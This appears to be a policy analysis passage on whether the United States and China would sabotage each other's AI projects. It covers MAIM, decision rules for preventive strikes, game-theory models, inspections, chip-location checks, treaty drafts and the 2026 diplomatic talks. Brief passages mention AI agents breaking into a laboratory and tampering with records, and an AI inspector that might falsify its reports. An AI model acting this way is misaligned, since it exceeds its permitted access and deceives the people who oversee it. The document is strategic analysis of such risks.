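Mazarr acknowledges that states may also act on a fear of dominance even if dominance is impossible. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. How seriously they took options that might destabilise relations with China depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage would bring. Stokes doubts that AGI automatically brings dominance, but he still wants the United States to rehearse stopping China. He also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese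 AGI, which suggests that he sees ways to recover from coming second.

Arguments like Fearon's can discourage an attack without fully convincing leaders. In the earlier illustration, a rival's dominance would do 100 units of harm and a covert attack had an expected loss of 20. A government that saw a 10 percent chance of dominance would hold back even if sabotage were certain to work, because sabotage would prevent only 10 units of expected harm. If it saw a 40 percent chance, reliable sabotage would look worthwhile, even if that estimate was badly wrong.

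### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, but he sees them as a basis for further steps, such as working together against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

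Mazarr's main proposal is resilience, which includes protecting AI projects from attack and strengthening infrastructure, cybersecurity and disaster recovery across society. He expects the main danger to be a series of limited disasters, such as an engineered disease, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or an AI that causes harm on its own. Striking Chinese data centers would do little about most of these.

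Frelinger and Mueller propose a related strategy, AGI Rideout, which combines a more resilient AI industry with new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it, so their strategy relies less than Mazarr's on a gradual takeoff. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that resilience also helps a country compete, because its net gain from AI depends on how much it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption.

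Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, consider heavy fortification of data centers provocative and suggest formal understandings against it. They point to the ABM Treaty, which preserved each superpower's vulnerability. Mazarr also draws on the Cold War but objects that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction by relying on the threat of a first strike.

Both have a point, because the superpowers protected their submarines but left their cities exposed. The disagreement is over whether a data center is more like a submarine or a city. If AI adds gradually to a country's strength, protecting data centers makes a first strike less tempting, much as protecting submarines did. But if a data center might produce a decisive advantage within months, protecting it is more like shielding cities from missiles, because its owner could then threaten others with little fear of being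 stopped.

Governments may have to choose before they know which comparison is right, since the strongest protection takes years to build. If they fortify their projects and takeoff then accelerates, rivals may be unable to stop a reckless project. If they leave their projects exposed and progress stays gradual, they will have put a valuable industry at risk for little benefit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes another RAND strategy, Freedom of Action, which involves spending money now to keep American options open because nobody knows how takeoff will go. This makes sense for intelligence and verification, which are useful at any speed, but is much harder to do with data centers because a government cannot both fortify them and leave them open to sabotage.

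A slow takeoff would need enforcement if it was slow only because governments had agreed to hold AI back. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public, letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and having countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Public research would shrink any one country's lead, but a country that secretly returned to full speed might regain it. The threat to destroy its chips would give it a reason not to try. Mazarr assumes in his case against such threats that progress is naturally gradual, but under this plan it would be gradual only while states kept the agreement.

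## Uncertainty and the incentive to strike early

A threat to destroy a rival's chips keeps the peace only if governments do not carry it out on mere suspicion. They are most tempted to do so when a takeoff is fast and hard to observe, because they then have weak evidence and little time to gather more.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, shows how a belief about a rival could lead to an attack. A government attacks if

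*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Here *q* is the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to win a decisive advantage. (Earlier, *q* stood for the chance of a mistaken attack.) *d* is the chance that an attack would stop the rival, *L* is the loss if the rival wins, and *C* is the loss from attacking, including the risk of retaliation.

If *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *d* is 0.5, the government attacks once its belief passes 40 percent. It may therefore attack while still thinking the rival is probably harmless. If its estimates are accurate, six in ten attacks launched at that threshold hit a project that was not about to win.

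The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. A government that feared for its country's survival might put *L* at 1,000, and would attack if it saw only a 4 percent chance that its rival was about to win. A government that expected an attack to start a nuclear war might put *C* at 100. If *L* was also 100, it would hold back even if it was certain that its rival was about to win, because the attack would have only a 50 percent chance of preventing the loss.

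### The value of a second look

So far the rule treats the decision as now or never. In a long detection window the government has another option, which is to gather more intelligence and attack later if the danger proves real. Suppose a second look would settle the question, and let *w* be the chance that it would come too late for an attack. Attacking at once is better than waiting only if

*q* > *C*/[*C* + *w*(*dL* − *C*)].

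With the same figures as before, the threshold changes as follows.

| Chance that waiting is too late | Belief needed to attack at once |
|---|---|
| 0% | No belief is high enough |
| 10% | 87% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 40% |

In a year-long takeoff, spying for another month might carry a 10 percent risk of acting too late, so the government would wait unless it was nearly sure. In a two-month takeoff, that risk might be 50 percent. In a two-week takeoff, there would be no time for more spying, and the threshold for striking would fall back to 40 percent.

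Extra time helps only if the government can use it to learn something. Suppose that after a second look the government would recognise a real bid 90 percent of the time and mistake a harmless project for one 10 percent of the time. The threshold would then be 86 percent, even with no risk of being late. If the second look revealed nothing, waiting would not help, and the threshold would be 40 percent however long the window was. A slow takeoff inside a company that outsiders cannot see into could therefore be almost as tempting to attack as a fast one.

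A rival's efforts to protect itself can have the same effect as a closing window. Suppose the rival is building an underground data center that will cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 30 percent by the time better intelligence arrives. The threshold for attacking at once is then 50 percent, even though the takeoff itself leaves plenty of time. Hardening makes an attack less attractive once construction is finished, but a government may be tempted to attack before then.

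### Mutual fear

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes the same choice between waiting and attacking. A frightened superpower that sees signs of a rival's breakthrough could decide that retaliation and escalation would be less bad than permanent domination. Arnold adds that this fear could be self-reinforcing, in what he calls a "preemptive spiral". Each government reasons that if it seems close to superintelligence, its rival will attack and defeat it, so it must attack first. Each also knows that the other is reasoning this way.

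A little extra fear might be enough to make a government attack. At a belief of 30 percent, an attack in the earlier example would prevent 15 units of expected loss but cause the government 20, so it holds back. Now suppose it also sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will otherwise attack first, and thinks that preempting that attack would spare it 30 units of harm. That raises the expected benefit by 6 units to 21, and the government attacks. Its rival may be making the same calculation, even if neither is attempting a recursion.

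But striking first would probably not spare a government much harm. A nuclear first strike might destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate, whereas an attack on data centers would leave a rival's missiles, and probably most of its hackers, able to strike back. A government whose own means of sabotage would survive an attack can wait and respond in kind. The spiral is therefore weaker than the nuclear one, at least for now. It would become stronger if states began to run their cyber forces on the same AI that the attack would disable.

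Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue, in a passage Mazarr later quoted, that nobody will know when a rival's AI has reached the critical moment, so each side will watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Misperceptions would multiply, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This warning does not depend on any advantage from going first.

This is a convincing account of a fast takeoff, in which a government might launch a prepared attack with only 40 percent confidence. It fits less well with Mazarr's own expectation of gradual progress. If AI advances in many small steps, a government that is unsure can usually wait for the next one. Leaders would be quick to attack only if they expected a sudden leap or believed they were about to lose their last chance.

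### Why rivals might not make a deal

War is wasteful, so two governments that foresee one should both prefer a bargain. James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states sometimes fight anyway. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his theory to superintelligence.

Delaney imagines that Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville in a war. If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 from the fighting whoever wins, Strongland can expect 70 from war and Weakville 10. Both would do better with any deal that gave Strongland between 70 and 90.

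Fearon's theory gives two main reasons why they might not reach one. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to exaggerate it. If Weakville thinks it has an even chance of winning, it expects to get 40 from a war and will concede no more than 60, which is less than Strongland will accept. Delaney mentions a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over a parade more than once to make its air force look larger. With AI, the private information is mainly about algorithms and unreleased models.

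The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal, which Delaney considers the more serious problem for AI. Countries normally punish a state that breaks a treaty by trading less with it or refusing to cooperate, but they could do little to a state with a decisive advantage, so even a sincere promise made beforehand would do little to reassure them. Delaney thinks rivals might gladly accept another country's superintelligence, rather than risk nuclear war, if they could rely on that country not to use it against them.

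Better information would therefore solve only part of the problem. Delaney generally favours transparency but notes that it could backfire, since a government might become more worried as it learned more about a rival's progress. In the decision rule, perfect information prevents attacks on harmless projects but raises *q* to 100 percent for a real bid. To prevent war in that case, the rival must give up the bid or make a promise that others can believe. Delaney suggests research into lie detection for leaders and into AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Both are speculative, and other governments would have to trust the test or inspect the AI.

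Delaney's pessimism depends on how likely superintelligence is to bring a decisive advantage. He puts the chance above 50 percent if one country builds it alone. A reader who had also studied the question replied that it was below 10 percent. In the earlier example, where the threshold for attacking was 40 percent, a government certain that its rival would build superintelligence first would attack if it accepted Delaney's estimate but hold back if it accepted the reader's.

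### Models in which both sides sabotage

Philip Root's June 2026 study for RAND models the contest as a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which both sides end up sabotaging each other.

In an invented example, two rival states each get a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each state does better by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0). Both therefore sabotage and get 1, though they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

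Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, each of which makes the contest more unstable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal later. Repetition may not have that effect here because a state that wins a decisive advantage need not fear later punishment.

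In the last version, both countries face growing dangers from misuse, loss of control or the spread of AI, which could make cooperation possible. Suppose that any sabotage makes the race more reckless and so lowers each side's payoff by 2. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back, so it has no reason to strike first. But if it expects to be sabotaged, it still does better by responding in kind, since it loses 1 instead of 2. Either peace or mutual sabotage can then last, depending on which each government expects.

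Root's results support the claim that states will want to sabotage one another's AI projects but offer little support for deterrence. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each side chooses without knowing what the other will do, so it cannot make its sabotage depend on whether its rival makes a bid.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND paper, models the pace of development instead of sabotage. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks, so it leaves out the misjudgements that make an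 early attack likely.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Game theory alone cannot show whether this or Root's simplest game is right, because its conclusions depend on the payoffs assumed, and the dispute is largely about how much governments would gain from winning and how much they fear shared risks.

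### Which states would be most likely to attack

In a 2025 working paper, Burdette and Demelash use the theory of preventive war to set out the variables that make such a war more likely, and they apply these variables to three scenarios. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and examine its political consequences, so their finding that war is unlikely in absolute terms does not depend on doubts about the technology. The finding rests on judgement, because no state has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI.

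The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches much the same conclusion but refers more broadly to preventive attacks and military action. It still describes only the probability of war as low, which leaves open how likely a limited strike would be. Covert sabotage, on which MAIM mainly relies, could be more likely than either.

In the RAND version, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the main variables are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. The first three have close counterparts in the decision rule. The fourth affects *L*, because falling behind a rival is much worse if the rival is likely to exploit its lead.

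Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to develop AGI to keep its lead. They would also have to believe that force could stop the rival without starting a general war that might destroy them. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs, which helps explain why the overall risk of war could be low.

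Both versions find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits poorly with MAIM, which predicts that the countries that are behind will attack the leader. The decision rule suggests that this may be because a state with AGI might use it to make its attacks more reliable and its defences stronger. If that raised *d* to 0.8 and cut *C* to 10, the state would attack a rival once its belief reached 12.5 percent, instead of 40 percent.

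The danger of an early strike may therefore persist, or even grow, after a state has built AGI. A slow takeoff gives followers time to catch up, but also gives the leader time to notice them and decide to stop them.

### The danger of a long approach

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She draws on Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten others because they cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. She points to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse because states cannot judge a rival's progress by counting missiles.

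Kreps therefore thinks that moving quickly could be safer if governments can observe the progress and agree on the risks. She suggests that AGI, once it exists, could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies could build separate simulation systems using common methods, so none of them would have to surrender control to an international body.

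A simple calculation supports part of this argument. If an ambiguous period carries a 2 percent risk of a mistaken attack each year, the total risk is about 26 percent over 15 years and 45 percent over 30. A one-year takeoff with a 10 percent risk would be much more dangerous than any single year of waiting, but safer overall. A long window helps a government facing any one alarm, but that benefit has to be weighed against the larger number of alarms it will face.

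The argument gives less reason to welcome a fast takeoff if it is hidden. Kreps assumes that the main governments and companies can follow progress through published tests, computing power and similar signs. Without that openness, a fast takeoff would replace years of moderate uncertainty with a few months of extreme uncertainty, when governments would have to make irreversible decisions. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opened its projects while its rival kept secrets might put itself at a disadvantage. AGI's help with forecasting would also come too late to prevent an attack during the takeoff.

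In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security when they hurry. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. If Brundage is closer to right, the long wait that worries Kreps will not happen, and governments need to improve visibility before a takeoff more than they need to speed it up.

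### Whether MAIM adds to the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja answer warnings that states could be too quick to strike by arguing that the race itself creates the danger, because states would threaten sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They see MAIM's measures as a way to reduce that danger.

They are right that it would be unfair to compare MAIM with a world in which no government considers sabotage. The useful comparison is between the same race with and without MAIM's measures. The result depends on how often states bid for superintelligence, how often rivals attack a real bid, and how often they attack a state that is holding back. The figures below are invented.

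| | Race without MAIM | MAIM works as intended | MAIM causes more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bid | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of attack if there is a bid | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of attack if there is no bid | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall chance of attack | 25% | 20% | 32% |
| Chance of a bid that nobody attacks | 30% | 4% | 4% |

If MAIM deters most bids and helps governments recognise harmless projects, it reduces the overall chance of attack, even though rivals attack real bids more often. If it makes governments quicker to attack on suspicion, the chance of attack rises. In both cases, far fewer bids go unopposed, so someone who fears superintelligence more than sabotage might prefer MAIM even if it makes attacks more common.

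Researchers could get some evidence from strategy games by giving some teams agreed red lines and inspections, giving others neither, and comparing how often each group attacks. The games should also test Mazarr's alternative of mutual promises not to attack, because MAIM could be better than an unmanaged race without being the best option.

The order in which governments adopt MAIM's measures could matter as much as the measures themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberweapons and also to open their projects to inspection. Better cyberweapons raise *d* and, by replacing missiles, lower *C*, so a government needs less evidence before an attack looks worthwhile. Inspections make a government less likely to suspect a harmless project. A government can build cyberweapons alone and in secret, but it needs its rival's consent for inspections, so the weapons will probably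 come first.

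## Proposals to make AI projects visible and lengthen the warning time

Inspections are one of several measures that could give governments more time and better evidence. Sabotage is in time only if detection lag, decision time and execution time total less than the detection window, and each measure changes a different part of that condition. Suppose again that rivals need three months to recognise a dangerous project, one month to decide and one to act. If the window is three months, they finish two months late. The table uses invented figures to show how much four measures might help.

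| Measure | What changes | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the red line a year earlier | Window grows to 15 months | 10 months to spare | States forgo or delay some uses of AI |
| Admit inspectors | Detection lag falls to half a month | Half a month to spare | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Install a remote off-switch | Execution time falls to almost nothing | 1 month late | A rival or a thief could misuse it |
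| Halve the pace of research | Window grows to 6 months | 1 month to spare | Benefits come later, and cheating pays more |

The off-switch alone fails because most of the rivals' time passes before they recognise the danger. Rivals would have a month and a half to spare if the off-switch were combined with inspectors.

### Limits on chips and training runs

MIRI prefers an earlier red line, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of computing power. This line would be fairly easy to monitor because chip factories and giant data centers are slow to build and hard to hide. MIRI accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The delay could be long because this line would keep developers from getting near the last step, whereas MAIM forbids only that step and lets ordinary AI keep improving.

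A ban on building large data centers would come too late, since the United States and China already have them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, covers existing chips. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations) and require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Monitoring would help enforce the training limit because 16 H100s, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring, would need about five years to reach that limit at 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

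That limit is strict: DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times as many operations to train as it allows. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody would be allowed to train a new model on that scale. Rahman estimates that a developer could still cheat and match DeepSeek-V3 in two years by using seven sites that each stayed within the 16-chip limit. Other governments would have up to two years to find this serious violation.

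Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after five years 10^24 operations will achieve what once took 32 times as many. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. A few people can work on an algorithm without a large data center, so a breach of this rule would be much harder to detect than an oversized training run.

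The proposal also acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that verification might leak sensitive information, and that some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. It presents the treaty as an end goal that states could approach in stages. It also argues that people who do not fear losing control of AI may have other reasons to support a halt.

Someone would also have to enforce the treaty. MIRI notes that in 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. An earlier red line gives governments more time to respond to a violation, but they still need a response that the violator fears.

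### Chip location and inspection

Limits on computing power need a way to check where chips are. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away but not nearer, although someone who had copied the chip's secret key could answer from elsewhere. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by the end of 2025.

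Location checks could help governments find smuggled or hidden chips, but they would not help detect a recursion in a declared data center, because the chips would not move.

On-site inspectors could count the chips, check how they were connected and compare records of what the chips had run with what the owner had declared. Inspections could cut the detection lag to days and also shorten the decision, since leaders would have less to argue about. But as of late 2026, the United States and China had no agreement to inspect each other's AI data centers, and engineers still had to develop much of the technology.

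In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare such measures.

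Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could eventually check data centers without exposing secrets. An AI inside the data center would analyse code and commands and send out only a daily yes or no on whether the owner was complying, which would reveal almost nothing about an algorithm. The system is still only a design, and both governments would have to trust the same AI. An AI inspector could clear a dangerous project or condemn a harmless one if it tampered with records, as the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in did, or made unnoticed mistakes, as METR's AI assistants did.

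Even an imperfect inspector could prevent many false alarms. In the earlier example of 20 projects, one of them a recursion, about two in three alarms raised by analysts watching from outside were false. If inspectors recognised 99 percent of recursions and mistook 1 percent of ordinary projects for recursions, about one alarm in six would be false.

Karl Mueller warns that sharing technology and being transparent about its development may calm a rival but will also tend to make the rival better able to attack.

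### The arms control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states would accept inspections of AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military versions look almost the same and are both used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would need deep access to tell the two versions apart, and because AI is so widely used, that access would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces, but an inspector of a general-purpose AI model might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it.

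Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military uses of AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and reach decisions in ways that people can follow. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted these standards. Companies would join because they might otherwise lose valuable markets.

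Their precedent is the long-range rocket. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched space rockets from above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

The cartel as proposed would do little for MAIM. A recursion and a customer-service chatbot could both be civilian projects at the same company, and a watermark on military AI would not distinguish them. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach milestones at nearly the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public, which excludes the fast, secret takeoff that is hardest for MAIM.

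Governments could require companies to keep the chips they use for AI research in separate buildings from the chips that serve customers, so that a rival could watch the research buildings grow. Companies would lose the freedom to move chips between the two uses, which is valuable when demand changes from week to week.

### Agreements to stay vulnerable

Seeing a project is of little use to rivals who cannot reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an agreement against heavy fortification, modeled on the 1972 ABM Treaty. The treaty at first allowed each superpower two defended sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles apiece, far too few to stop a full nuclear attack. Since neither could shield its cities, neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. An agreement against fortification would likewise leave each side exposed to the other's response. It would keep execution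 time from growing, but it would not lengthen the warning time.

The analogy is weak in several ways. Mueller points out that the superpowers were vulnerable mainly because physics makes missile defence difficult and a few warheads can do so much damage. The treaty restrained something that would have worked poorly anyway. Burying or dispersing an AI project, by contrast, could work well enough to be tempting. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because the industry is large, privately owned and has many duplicate parts.

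Compliance would also be harder to check. Satellites could photograph the large radars that missile defences needed, and could spot the digging for an underground data center, but no photograph would show good computer security. No government could sensibly ban good security, since companies need it against thieves and terrorists.

Putting data centers far from cities is a more modest measure. It would make an attack less deadly, so leaders might attack sooner. Under the earlier decision rule, a government that would lose 20 units by attacking attacks once it is 40 percent sure that its rival is about to win. If remote siting cut that loss to 10, the government would attack once it was 20 percent sure. Attacks on harmless projects could therefore become more common.

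A joint off-switch would let governments stop a project without breaking anything. If any one government could use it, a rival could shut down a whole commercial industry by mistake or during a trade dispute. If all of them had to agree, the project's owner could veto a shutdown, so the switch would help only when the owner also wanted to stop, for instance after losing control of its AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "Off Switch" more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. It rates the risk of war as low if states build these means and eventually halt development, and high if they rely on threats of sabotage. These ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour a halt but concede that it would be difficult to implement.

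### The circularity objection

Nearly all of these measures need a rival's consent, which MAIM is supposed to secure by threatening sabotage. MIRI's circularity objection applies again here, because without inspections states do not know which rival projects are dangerous enough to threaten. A state that refuses inspections may therefore have little to fear, and so little reason to accept them.

A government could try to break the circle by punishing any refusal to admit inspectors, which anyone can see. But a refusal is weak evidence of a recursion. Suppose one of 20 projects is a recursion and its owner refuses inspectors, as do the owners of five harmless projects who want to protect trade secrets. Only one of the six projects that refuse is then a recursion. A one-in-six chance might justify a tariff or a ban on chip sales, but hardly an attack.

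MIRI sees no precedent for coercing a state into openness in this way, and adds that anything the state revealed would need the utmost scrutiny. Iran is at least a partial precedent. Sanctions on its banks and oil exports helped bring about the 2015 agreement in which it accepted closer nuclear inspections. But the agreement came almost nine years after the first United Nations sanctions, and the countries applying the pressure were far stronger than Iran, an advantage that neither the United States nor China has over the other.

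The gradual move to verification that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for looks more promising if spies can supply the first evidence. Suppose spies find a suspicious sign in 60 percent of recursions and 10 percent of harmless projects. If a project's owner has refused inspectors, finding the sign there raises the chance that the project is a recursion from one in six to about 55 percent, provided the two clues are independent. A government could then press for an inspection of that project, and what it learned would help it judge the next one.

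Despite this objection, governments might still win transparency by threatening sabotage, but they would need some evidence to start with and time for several rounds of pressure and bargaining. They would have to begin well before a fast takeoff, when the threat would also be least believable.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to launch talks on AI safety, without any open threat of sabotage. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials told Chow (2026) that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If they are right, even talks that produced no agreement could slightly shorten the detection lag.

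Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first dialogue took place in September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it the "AI Dialogue".

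Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American announcement did not define what would count as an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

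A working channel between governments could prevent some mistaken attacks. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory, the US government could have explained that nobody had ordered the break-in. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. A government that was secretly backing a recursion would not report it.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent had in mind tests before a model's release, which could miss a recursion that a company ran with models it never meant to release.

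EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If the agreement covers strikes on data centers, it rules out a fully automatic response to a recursion. A human would always need some time to decide, which would make an accidental attack less likely but a very fast takeoff harder to stop.

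The agreement does not limit AI research. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Slowing the frontier

A deliberate slowdown would lengthen the detection window directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must improve its capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted companies and countries to cooperate, with more outside observers.

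A slower pace would help deterrence by giving rivals more time to respond and less reason to attack. Twenty years of ordinary progress would take two years if research went ten times faster than normal, but six months if it went 40 times faster. A four-month lead would also be smaller at the slower pace, equal to just over three years of ordinary progress instead of more than 13.

Cheating would also bring a larger advantage under a slowdown. If everyone else kept to ten times the normal pace, a company that secretly moved at 40 times the normal pace would gain two and a half years of normal progress on them every month. A slowdown therefore needs verification at least as much as MAIM does.

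OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company winning the race. The Trump administration played down the danger. In November Amodei (2026) followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

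Voluntary steps by one company would not lengthen the warning time much if its competitors kept going. Observers could be more useful, because they might learn within days that a company had fully automated its research. But if they reported only to the company or to Washington, China would be no better informed. The new incident channel could carry their findings to Beijing if both governments agreed to treat the start of fully automated research as an incident and China let observers into its own laboratories.
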